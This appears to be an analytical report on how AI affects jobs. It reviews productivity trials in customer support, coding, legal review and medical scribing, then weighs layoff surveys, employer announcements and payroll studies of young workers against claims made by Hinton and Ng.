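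The system had processed transcripts of millions of conversations to find which answers left customers happy, and it suggested those answers to staff. This helped newcomers a great deal, but the answers it suggested to veterans were mostly ones they already used. The result bears on Ng's claim that experience gives people an advantage over AI, because the software drew on the experience in the transcripts and passed some of it on to people who had been there a few weeks. Brynjolfsson doesn't think AI always narrows the gap between workers.

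A 14% gain is much smaller than Hinton's fivefold one. If customers called no more often than before, a call centre would need 88 workers for every 100 it used to employ. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, it would need 91. Employment would still fall, as Hinton says, but the loss would be modest. This study tested only a system that advised workers, and one that answered customers by itself could remove far more jobs.

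### Software development

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports on trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which of 4,867 developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, which was then mainly an autocomplete for code. The study measured output using "pull requests", the finished changes that developers submit for colleagues to review before merging them into a program.

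METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, instead measured how long tasks took. In its trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks on projects they already worked on. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) collected data from ten of the same developers and 47 new ones.

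*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers the most recent tools. The researchers studied Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, from January to April 2026. Because this was not a randomized trial, they used the records of colleagues who never used the agents to estimate what early users would have produced without them.

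| AI tools and developers | Effect of AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022–23, three companies | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Early-2025 assistants, 16 experienced developers | tasks took 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late-2025 agents, 10 of the same developers | tasks took 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late-2025 agents, 47 new developers | tasks took 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
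| Early-2026 agents, Microsoft engineers | 24% more merged pull requests | 14.5% to 33.7% more |

Before the slowdown in early 2025, economists had predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%. Even afterwards, the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. These errors are a good reason to distrust impressions of how much AI helps, including those of employers such as Ng. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier errors, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

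The slowdown also fits Ng's argument about context. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had knowledge of them that Claude 3.7 lacked. But if that knowledge explains the slowdown, the advantage it gave them seems to have shrunk within a year. The later estimates are uncertain, and their ranges include no effect, yet METR thinks they are probably too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks for which the coin toss ruled out AI.

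Coding tools may have improved even though the top and bottom rows show similar gains, because Microsoft's engineers had used older versions of Copilot for years and the 24% came on top of whatever those already provided. The figure has other weaknesses. Engineers decided for themselves whether to use the agents, and someone can produce more pull requests by making each one smaller. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools. But they checked their method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have.

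Junior developers at Microsoft gained more from autocomplete than senior ones did. With the 2026 agents, junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level staff.

### Legal work

Hinton said that paralegals' work is disappearing because AI does it better than people. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested something close to the claim that AI does this work better. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The researchers asked 66 law students to check whether the paperwork for default judgments in debt cases met seven legal requirements. Some students, chosen at random, saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with links to the relevant passages. They were 25.9% faster and 6% more accurate than the others.

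The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so Hinton was right about this task, even with a model that is now old. Students who used the assistant beat it on six of the seven by one to three percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some bad advice on questions that unaided students got right. If the gain is real, an employer still has to decide whether it is worth a person's wage, or whether a person has to take responsibility for the decision anyway.

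Courts may do better to spend the saved time checking cases more carefully than to cut staff. In Los Angeles, the court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each of these cases. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 such cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused. If an office makes such mistakes because it is overworked, it can use AI to check cases properly with the staff it has.

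Gains can be larger when the task is writing. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which law students used either a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps, or a system that looks up outside sources. Their productivity rose by 30% to more than 100% on tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints. But the students were doing set exercises and did not have to find clients, chase missing documents or decide how many paralegals to employ.

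### Doctors' notes

Hinton used health care as his example of work where greater efficiency would lead to more treatment, and Li hoped AI would relieve nurses of paperwork. The best evidence on paperwork concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In simulated visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe reduced documentation from 36% of the visit to 11%, a 69% reduction.

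Real clinics have saved much less time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to a scribe called Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. According to a summary of the paper, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, while DAX Copilot made no significant difference. If notes take up 36% of a real visit too, a 9.5% saving frees only about 3% of a doctor's time. Another randomized trial, described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, found that clinicians saved about 22 minutes a day and felt less exhausted.

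Hinton's argument depends on whether patients get more care. A study that included the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. RheumNow reports that the users saw half a patient more per week. For a doctor with 50 appointments a week, that is 1% more. The increase is in the direction Hinton expected, but it is far too small to show how demand would respond if AI made doctors several times as productive.

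The Los Angeles trial enrolled only physicians, so it is at best indirect evidence about Li's nurses.

### Do jobs get broader?

Ng said that developers and marketers use the time AI saves them to take on more kinds of work. Studies that measure only speed can't test this, but a few researchers have also looked at what work people do.

The largest experiment gives him little support. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms during 2023 and 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. People who used it regularly spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less. They spent as long in meetings as before and wrote about as many documents, so Dillon and colleagues conclude that these workers didn't take on new responsibilities.

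That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote. A marketing coordinator who switched from writing event invitations to writing strategy papers might have looked unchanged to them. The median participant also had just one close colleague with access to the tool, and a team can hardly redistribute its work when most members don't have the tool.

European survey data similarly show no detectable effect of AI itself on job tasks at this early stage, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026). People who use generative AI at work are more likely to say that technology has added or removed tasks in their jobs, but the paper attributes most of this difference to their occupations and countries.

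The evidence for Ng's claim is stronger among developers who use coding agents. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, tracked 5,838 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they began using Claude Code in 2025 and early 2026. Afterwards they worked in 0.83 more programming languages a month on average and contributed to 1.5 more projects. Quispe rightly does not claim that the agent caused these increases, since a developer may start using Claude Code because she has taken on a project in an unfamiliar language. Microsoft's engineers gave similar accounts. One told Murphy-Hill and colleagues about splitting a huge test project into five files, a change the engineer would never have attempted before.

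The most detailed description comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, who spent eight months observing a technology company with 200 employees. She and Aruna Ranganathan found that employees with AI tools began doing work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have tried. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that employees also sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and that many felt busier than before. The study had no comparison company, so some of this might have happened without AI.

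Ng therefore seems to be right about many developers who use recent agents, but there is no sign of the same change among office workers who used the AI assistants of 2023 and 2024. None of these studies looks at marketers separately. Even where jobs broaden, some of the extra work may come from colleagues, as it did at the company Ye observed, and those colleagues may then have less to do.

### Why output per worker doesn't settle the question

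These studies measure the output of people who already have jobs. In a typical trial, the employer keeps both groups on the payroll while researchers count pull requests or time their work. Because this design holds the number of jobs fixed, it can't show whether the firm will later hire fewer people or find enough new customers to need more.

The large productivity gains for beginners don't show whether employers will hire more or fewer of them. An employer whose new support staff have become 35% more productive might hire more of them because they now do nearly as well as higher-paid veterans, or fewer because each can handle more customers.

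Most of the trials also compare people using AI with people working without it, so they don't measure what happens when AI does the work with no person involved, which is Hinton's main worry. A firm that fully automates a job has no workers left to put in either group.

Cui and colleagues describe a second Copilot experiment at Accenture, which the company abandoned after a large layoff affected 42% of the participants. They don't attribute the layoff to AI. It left them without data on who had used Copilot, so they reported the results in an appendix and excluded them from the 26% average. Including the experiment, with a rough estimate of who had used Copilot, lowers the average to 21%.

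## What laid-off workers and employers say about AI

Workplace experiments keep the number of jobs fixed, so evidence about job losses has to come from other sources, such as laid-off workers and their former employers. At Ai4, Ng cited a chief executive's survey of laid-off people and said AI had replaced 1.4% of them, according to Buntz.

### Ng's 1.4%

Ng didn't name the executive or the survey, and the figure doesn't seem to appear in any published survey. We therefore don't know how many people answered, where they lived or how the question was worded.

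SAMAA TV mistakenly reported that AI had adversely affected about 1.5% of all jobs, whereas Ng's figure was that AI had replaced 1.4% of people laid off. In a town with 10,000 jobs where employers lay off 500 people in a year, Ng's figure would mean that AI cost seven people their jobs, while SAMAA TV's would mean that it harmed 150 jobs, about 20 times as many. "Adversely affected" is also broader than "replaced", since it could include someone who kept her job on lower pay.

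We can't calculate how many people AI has replaced from Ng's 1.4% unless we also know how many people lost their jobs. If employers in the same town laid off 5,000 people, 1.4% would be 70.

### What workers say

The polling company Gallup asked a similar question in early 2026 and got a similar answer. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words, and only 1% cited AI or automation. Buntz reports that 11% cited budget cuts and another 11% cited economic conditions. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* adds that 15% cited restructuring or downsizing and 3% cited the elimination of their role.

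Of this group, 80% had lost their jobs within the past year. The group was small, since only 6% of the unemployed adults Gallup questioned were out of work because of a layoff, and Gallup didn't ask anyone who had already found another job. James and Pendell also warn that words like "restructuring" may hide decisions in which AI played a part.

Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing software, got a very different answer when it asked laid-off workers directly whether AI or automation had played a role in their job loss. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, 22% said their employer had told them that automation replaced their role. Another 31% suspected that AI was involved but had no confirmation. Someone who lost her job in a reorganisation might tell Gallup "restructuring" and still tell Resume Genius that AI had something to do with it.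 Mentioning AI in the question also prompts people to think of it, and "automation" includes older technology such as self-service checkouts. Even so, these differences don't fully explain why 22% had heard it from their employer when only 1% of Gallup's group mentioned it.

*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans, conducted by the polling company YouGov between 30 July and 4 August 2026, just before the Ai4 session. Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, commissioned it. YouGov asked respondents whether, since 2023, they had "lost a job due to AI", for example because AI had automated their old tasks. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, while the rest were unsure. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems, and 9% said they had won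 a promotion that they believed was related to AI.

Dixon describes himself as an AI pessimist and was surprised that so few people reported losing a job. But his 3% is a share of workers, which is what SAMAA TV thought it was reporting, and it is twice SAMAA TV's figure. Dixon's figure may also be too low, because the survey excluded everyone out of work, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

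It could also be too high. About 38 people answered yes, and if one respondent in 50 clicked the wrong answer or wasn't paying attention, that could account for 25 of them. The respondents had also volunteered for YouGov's online panel, so they may differ from other workers. And as Dixon points out, people often can't be sure whether AI was responsible for a change in their job.

Gallup found that laid-off workers had used AI less often than people in work, which seems to support Ng's advice to learn to use AI but is not evidence that a worker who starts using it will be safer. Among laid-off workers, 62% had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work. In the technology industry, workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have lost their jobs in a layoff as those who used it more often. Even after accounting for age, education and industry, Gallup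 found that non-users were more likely to have lost their jobs. But employers may give AI tools first to the teams they most want to keep, and Gallup says that differences in skills or roles could explain the gap.

### What employers announce

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694 cuts, about 5% of the total.

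AI's share jumped partly because other cuts fell, though the number of cuts attributed to AI also more than doubled. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the drop came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

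The share also changed sharply during the year. Subtracting the totals up to July, given in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), from the later ones gives the following:

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

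A handful of large announcements can move the figures this much, whereas AI can't have become much less able to replace workers in August and then recovered in November. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Procter & Gamble, which makes detergents and nappies in Ohio and elsewhere, said that month it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30%, and named AI among its reasons. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year before, so this plan probably accounts for most of the sector's total and perhaps for most of the cuts employers attributed to AI.

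Procter & Gamble gave itself until 2030 to carry out the plan. Challenger counts job cuts in the month employers announce them, although the jobs may disappear years later or not at all. In the week before the November count came out, first-time claims for unemployment benefits were at 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026).

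### What executives plan

Surveys of executives can include plans that employers haven't announced. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of 750 finance chiefs at American firms. Of these, 44% planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The researchers calculated that the cuts would total about 502,000 jobs, about half of them white-collar, or 0.4% of the 125 million jobs in their estimate. Smaller firms planned to hire more technical staff, which would offset some of the losses.

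By the end of November, employers had publicly attributed well under a third of that number to AI. They may have cut fewer jobs than they planned, made the cuts without announcing them, or announced them and given another reason.

Two consulting firms published surveys in 2026 that seem to contradict each other. Between 26 January and 17 February, KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of American companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 9% planned to cut their workforce that year because of AI investments, while 55% expected to hire more people as a direct result of AI. Mercer surveyed 825 top executives and 1,650 heads of human resources, and NDTV reports that 99% of the executives expected AI to lead to at least some job losses within two years.

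The survey results differ mostly because the questions differed. Suppose a bank plans to close a billing team of 50 people and hire 80 engineers to run its AI systems. Its chief executive could truthfully tell KPMG that AI will increase hiring and Mercer that it will lead to some job losses. The bank's finance chief would belong to the 44% who planned AI-related cuts. Mercer's question also covered two years rather than one, and almost any large employer can expect to lose a few jobs to AI in that time. NDTV wrote that almost every employer "is planning to cut jobs due to AI", which goes further than what the executives said.

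Results differ even among KPMG's own surveys, depending on the period covered. In the summer of 2025, 35% of the chief executives it surveyed worldwide were planning AI-related reductions in some parts of their business over the next two to five years. KPMG's chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Axios that most companies were not yet seeing a return on the AI they were using, which may explain why so few planned cuts for the current year.

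The finance chiefs' answers are the most useful of the three because they can be converted into a number of jobs. Counting the executives who expect cuts gives the same weight to a firm that will lose two jobs as to one that will lose 20,000.

### The answers on one scale

Challenger's 21% and Gallup's 1% are shares of different totals, so they don't contradict each other. Most people who lose their jobs, such as waiters let go by a restaurant, never appear in a corporate announcement. James and Pendell cite official figures showing 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, while Challenger counted an average of 63,000 announced cuts a month that year.

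If every month were like March, American employers would dismiss about 22.8 million people a year. This annual figure allows a rough comparison of the sources. The table assumes that Ng's survey was American and spreads YouGov's job losses evenly since the start of 2023, using the finance-chief study's figure of 125 million jobs.

| Source | Jobs lost to AI in a year | Share of layoffs and discharges |
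|---|---|---|
| Challenger's count for 2026 | 155,000 | 0.7% |
| Gallup's laid-off workers | 228,000 | 1% |
| Ng's unnamed survey | 319,000 | 1.4% |
| Finance chiefs' plans for 2026 | 502,000 | 2.2% |
| YouGov's employed workers | 1 million | 4.6% |
| Resume Genius, workers whose employer told them | 5 million | 22% |

The Resume Genius figure would mean that automation eliminated 4% of American jobs every year, far more than the finance chiefs planned, so it is probably much too high for the country as a whole. The other estimates differ by a factor of nearly seven, but all are below 1% of jobs a year, which supports Ng's claim that AI has caused only a small share of layoffs so far.

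These percentages are probably somewhat too low as shares of true layoffs, because the official total also includes people fired for misconduct and people whose seasonal work ended. Even Challenger's count, about 155,000 people a year, is not trivial, and it rose by 160% in one year.

### Block: one layoff, several causes

Counting layoffs by cause assumes that each layoff has one, and the cuts at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, show how hard the cause can be to identify. In February 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut roughly 4,000 jobs, close to 40% of the workforce. According to Buntz, he presented the cuts as a bet that AI tools had changed what it takes to build and run a business, and told shareholders he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's share price rose about 22%.

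Buntz also lists reasons to doubt that AI was the whole explanation. Block had grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 at its peak. Its share price had fallen a long way over five years, and it had laid people off in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 cut left it with about 6,000 employees, still far more than in 2019. If Block had simply hired too many people, it might have ended up at a similar size without AI.

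The productivity gains researchers have measured are also too small to explain a cut of this size. To produce as much with 60% of its staff, Block would need each remaining employee to produce 67% more. Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more code changes after they adopted coding agents in early 2026. If everyone at Block gained that much, the company could do the same work with 81% of its staff, which would explain about half of the cut. That assumption is generous, because many of Block's employees don't write code.

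The rest would have to come from work that Block gave up, staff who had too little to do, or productivity gains that Dorsey expected later. He called the decision a bet, so expected gains probably played some part. Cheapism reports that in a December 2025 *Harvard Business Review* survey of 1,006 executives worldwide, only 2% said their organisations had made large cuts because of AI already in use, while far more said they had cut jobs or slowed hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

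But AI was probably more than an excuse. Block had been overstaffed and had a weak share price for years before 2026 without cutting this deeply. It seems likely that Dorsey had jobs he could cut because Block had hired too many people, and that he cut so many at once because of AI. If so, no figure for the jobs lost to AI at Block is exactly right. Someone counting employers' stated reasons could attribute all 4,000 cuts to AI, while a former employee who remembers the earlier rounds might tell Gallup that the company was restructuring.

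### Why companies change their explanation

Employers know more than workers about why they cut jobs, but they also have more reason to choose their words carefully. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (August 2026) describes how their public statements have changed. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said AI had helped him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". In May 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs while its chief executive outlined plans for smaller, "AI-native" teams.

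By that summer, other companies were denying that AI had caused their layoffs. The online marketplace Etsy said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI". Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated in July. Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers directly, cut 20% of its staff and said the decision was not based on a belief that AI could replace people. All three also said AI was changing how they worked or which skills they needed.

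Employers have reasons both to blame AI for layoffs and to avoid doing so. Investors want evidence that expensive AI systems are paying off, and "AI made us more efficient" sounds better to them than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* reports accusations that employers use AI to cover up such failings. Salesforce has a further motive because it sells AI customer-service software and its own call centre serves as an advertisement. But employees and job applicants don't want to work for a company that seems eager to replace them. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, told Axios that such a reputation can "taint" a company.

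This change in wording may help explain why AI's share of announced cuts was so low between August and October. Some employers who would have cited AI in the spring may have given another reason in September. Challenger can't correct for this, because it records the reasons employers give.

The denials can also be true and still leave out much of AI's effect. If a company has five people writing product descriptions, and AI helps one of them do the work of all five, the company can lay off the other four and say that no machine replaced them. Benioff's figures, if right, are more troubling for Ng's side of the argument. A drop from 9,000 to 5,000 is a 44% cut in the kind of work Hinton named. The best-known trial of an AI assistant for support staff would imply a cut of 12% or less.

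### What neither side can report

Laid-off workers often can't easily judge whether AI played a part in their layoffs. Resume Genius reported that 26% of them knew about a restructuring or wider changes but did not learn that their own job was at risk until they were laid off. Workers weren't present when managers discussed budgets, and a manager who expects AI to save money next year may tell staff that the layoffs are to cut costs. Workers' answers are therefore likely to miss AI's indirect effects, though some people also blame AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway.

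Another Gallup analysis compares staffing changes at employers with at least 10,000 people, without asking what caused them. Where the employer had adopted AI, 33% of employees said its workforce was shrinking and 30% said it was growing. Where it hadn't, 23% said it was shrinking and 36% said it was growing. This difference is larger than one would expect if AI mattered as little as the 1% suggests. But technology companies tend to adopt AI early, and some of them, like Block, had hired too many people during the pandemic, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

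The questions put to workers and employers also cover only jobs that someone held and lost. A company can save as much by leaving a job unfilled as by dismissing someone, and it avoids severance pay and bad publicity. In January 2026, someone at a small American education and training business told S&P Global that many companies were "utilizing AI where they would have recruited a young person". Someone who was never hired has no layoff to describe to Gallup, and the company has no job cut to announce, so any sign of the loss has to come from employment records.

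## What employment records show

Payroll and government records count everyone in work, so they can reveal jobs that employers left unfilled as well as jobs they cut, but they don't show why. To find out whether AI is responsible, researchers compare workers AI is expected to affect strongly with similar workers it is expected to affect less. Their conclusions depend on how similar the two groups are.

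### Young people in exposed occupations

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The title compares early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) to the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of gas. The first version came out in August 2025, and the latest follows employment up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer-support study.

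The researchers use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. They keep only firms that appear in every month from January 2021, because otherwise a new ADP client would look like a burst of hiring. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings that other researchers produced with OpenAI's GPT-4, and divide the list into fifths. Then they count the workers of each age in each fifth and compare the counts with those for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

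| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up 10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | up about 10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | up about 4% |
| All ages, all occupations | up about 6% |

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report that 19% fewer young people worked in exposed occupations in June 2026 than if their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations since November 2022. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, 89 did so in June 2026, and there would have been 110 at the faster growth rate. The actual fall was therefore 11%, and about half of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

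If exposed occupations were simply having a few bad years, we would expect employers to need fewer 40-year-olds too, but they have added them. This comparison with older workers isn't conclusive, because struggling firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a hiring freeze most hurts people looking for a first job. Exposed occupations also tend to require a degree, so more of their recruits first enter work at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and another among people aged 18 to 21.

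Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Workers of every age have been leaving their jobs at a lower rate since 2022, and among the young the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. This helps explain how the shortfall can grow while only 1% of laid-off workers surveyed by Gallup blame AI. There may also be some extra layoffs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite Hyman and others, who studied Californian unemployment claims and found suggestive evidence that exposed workers with degrees were losing their jobs more often.

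The type of AI use also matters. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its Claude models and sorts these uses into automation and augmentation. When two occupations differed by one standard deviation on the automation measure, which is a typical gap, employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less in the one with more automation. The difference shrank with age and was close to zero for people over 50. More augmentation went with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

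The study also fits Ng's idea that people have a context advantage, since context seems to protect the workers who have it. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the textbook kind that AI can learn too. Only the first pattern remains statistically significant after the researchers account for education.

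Pay has hardly moved, and among young people starting a new job, real base pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. ADP's base-pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed, well-paid occupations, so employers could have cut bonuses or shares without the cuts appearing in this data.

### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and offshoring

Several other things happened to office work at about the time ChatGPT appeared. To test whether they were the cause, the researchers compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. They then repeated the comparison among occupations that were alike in some other respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates. If interest rates were the cause, the gap should close in that second comparison.

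| What the comparison allows for | How much less young employment grew in the most exposed fifth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points | 11 to 25 points less |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 points less |
| Working from home | 15 points | 6 to 24 points less |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | 19 points less to 1 point more |
| All three together | 8 points | 19 points less to 3 points more |

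**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the economists Iscenko and Curto Millet have suggested that this explains much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A second objection, which doesn't depend on that measure, is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

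**Overhiring in the pandemic.** Technology firms, including Block, hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. But the result barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and the gap shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. They also found that by mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, compared with 2018–19. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and the reversal was complete by November 2022. A firm that has hired too many people should stop shrinking once it is back to its normal size, so overhiring can't easily explain the 17 points that followed.

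**Tax rules.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct all their research and development spending from their taxable income at once. The change covered software development, so it made programmers more expensive to employ in the short run, until Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. The researchers again respond that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The tax rule therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of the fall in employment among young programmers.

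**Offshoring and remote work.** If a job can be done from home, employers may be able to move it abroad, and managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see. To test both ideas, the researchers looked at AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, and found the same slower growth for young workers. Online banking could explain some of the slowdown among tellers. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and professional profiles on social media, and found that remote work explained much of the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues copied their method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and nobody has shown which data are better.

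Education is a harder problem for the study than any of these, because controlling for it halves the gap. Students learned less during the pandemic, so employers may be hiring fewer new graduates because they are less well prepared. But exposed occupations are mostly graduate occupations, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. AI is also good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of poor schooling.

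The more detailed results are mixed evidence for AI's role. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI lost workers and the least exposed gained them, with a gap visible up to the age of 30. Graduates' poor preparation can't explain that. But in occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment among young workers fell almost regardless of exposure, which is hard to blame on AI.

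The headline figure also calls for some caution. Earlier versions of the study emphasised comparisons within the same firm, which gave declines of 13% and later 16%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest revision, reports that after the researchers improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates still showed a decline but depended more on how the calculation was set up. The study now leads with the simple 19% gap, which is easier to understand but does less to rule out other causes.

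The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which runs the project, also doesn't attribute all of the declines to AI. Its *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, notes that with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had other causes. This is plausible, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot in the first months of 2023. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but by less than 19%, and possibly by less than half that.

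### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures what AI could do, but some firms in highly exposed industries barely use it. If AI is causing the decline in junior jobs, the decline should be larger at firms that have adopted AI.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, legal work and software development, which are close to the three kinds of work that Hinton and Ng argued about. By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%.

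They then did the same for workplaces. Like the American researchers, they found that employment of young people was falling in exposed occupations. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't, even where the employer had also paid for training and a company chatbot. If two law firms each cut their junior staff by 5% and only one uses AI, the AI probably isn't the reason.

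The study can only compare workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. Its records also stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in everyday use and before much of the widening that ADP's records show. Still, Denmark had a similar decline in young people's employment that employers' use of chatbots does not explain, so it is riskier to assume that AI caused the early part of the American decline.

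Humlum and Vestergaard found that work was changing even though the totals were flat. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of the tools, such as checking what the AI had written, compared with 8% elsewhere. These new tasks are a small amount of the reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Chatbot users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. Ng would probably see this as support for his advice to learn the tools, but ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to change jobs.

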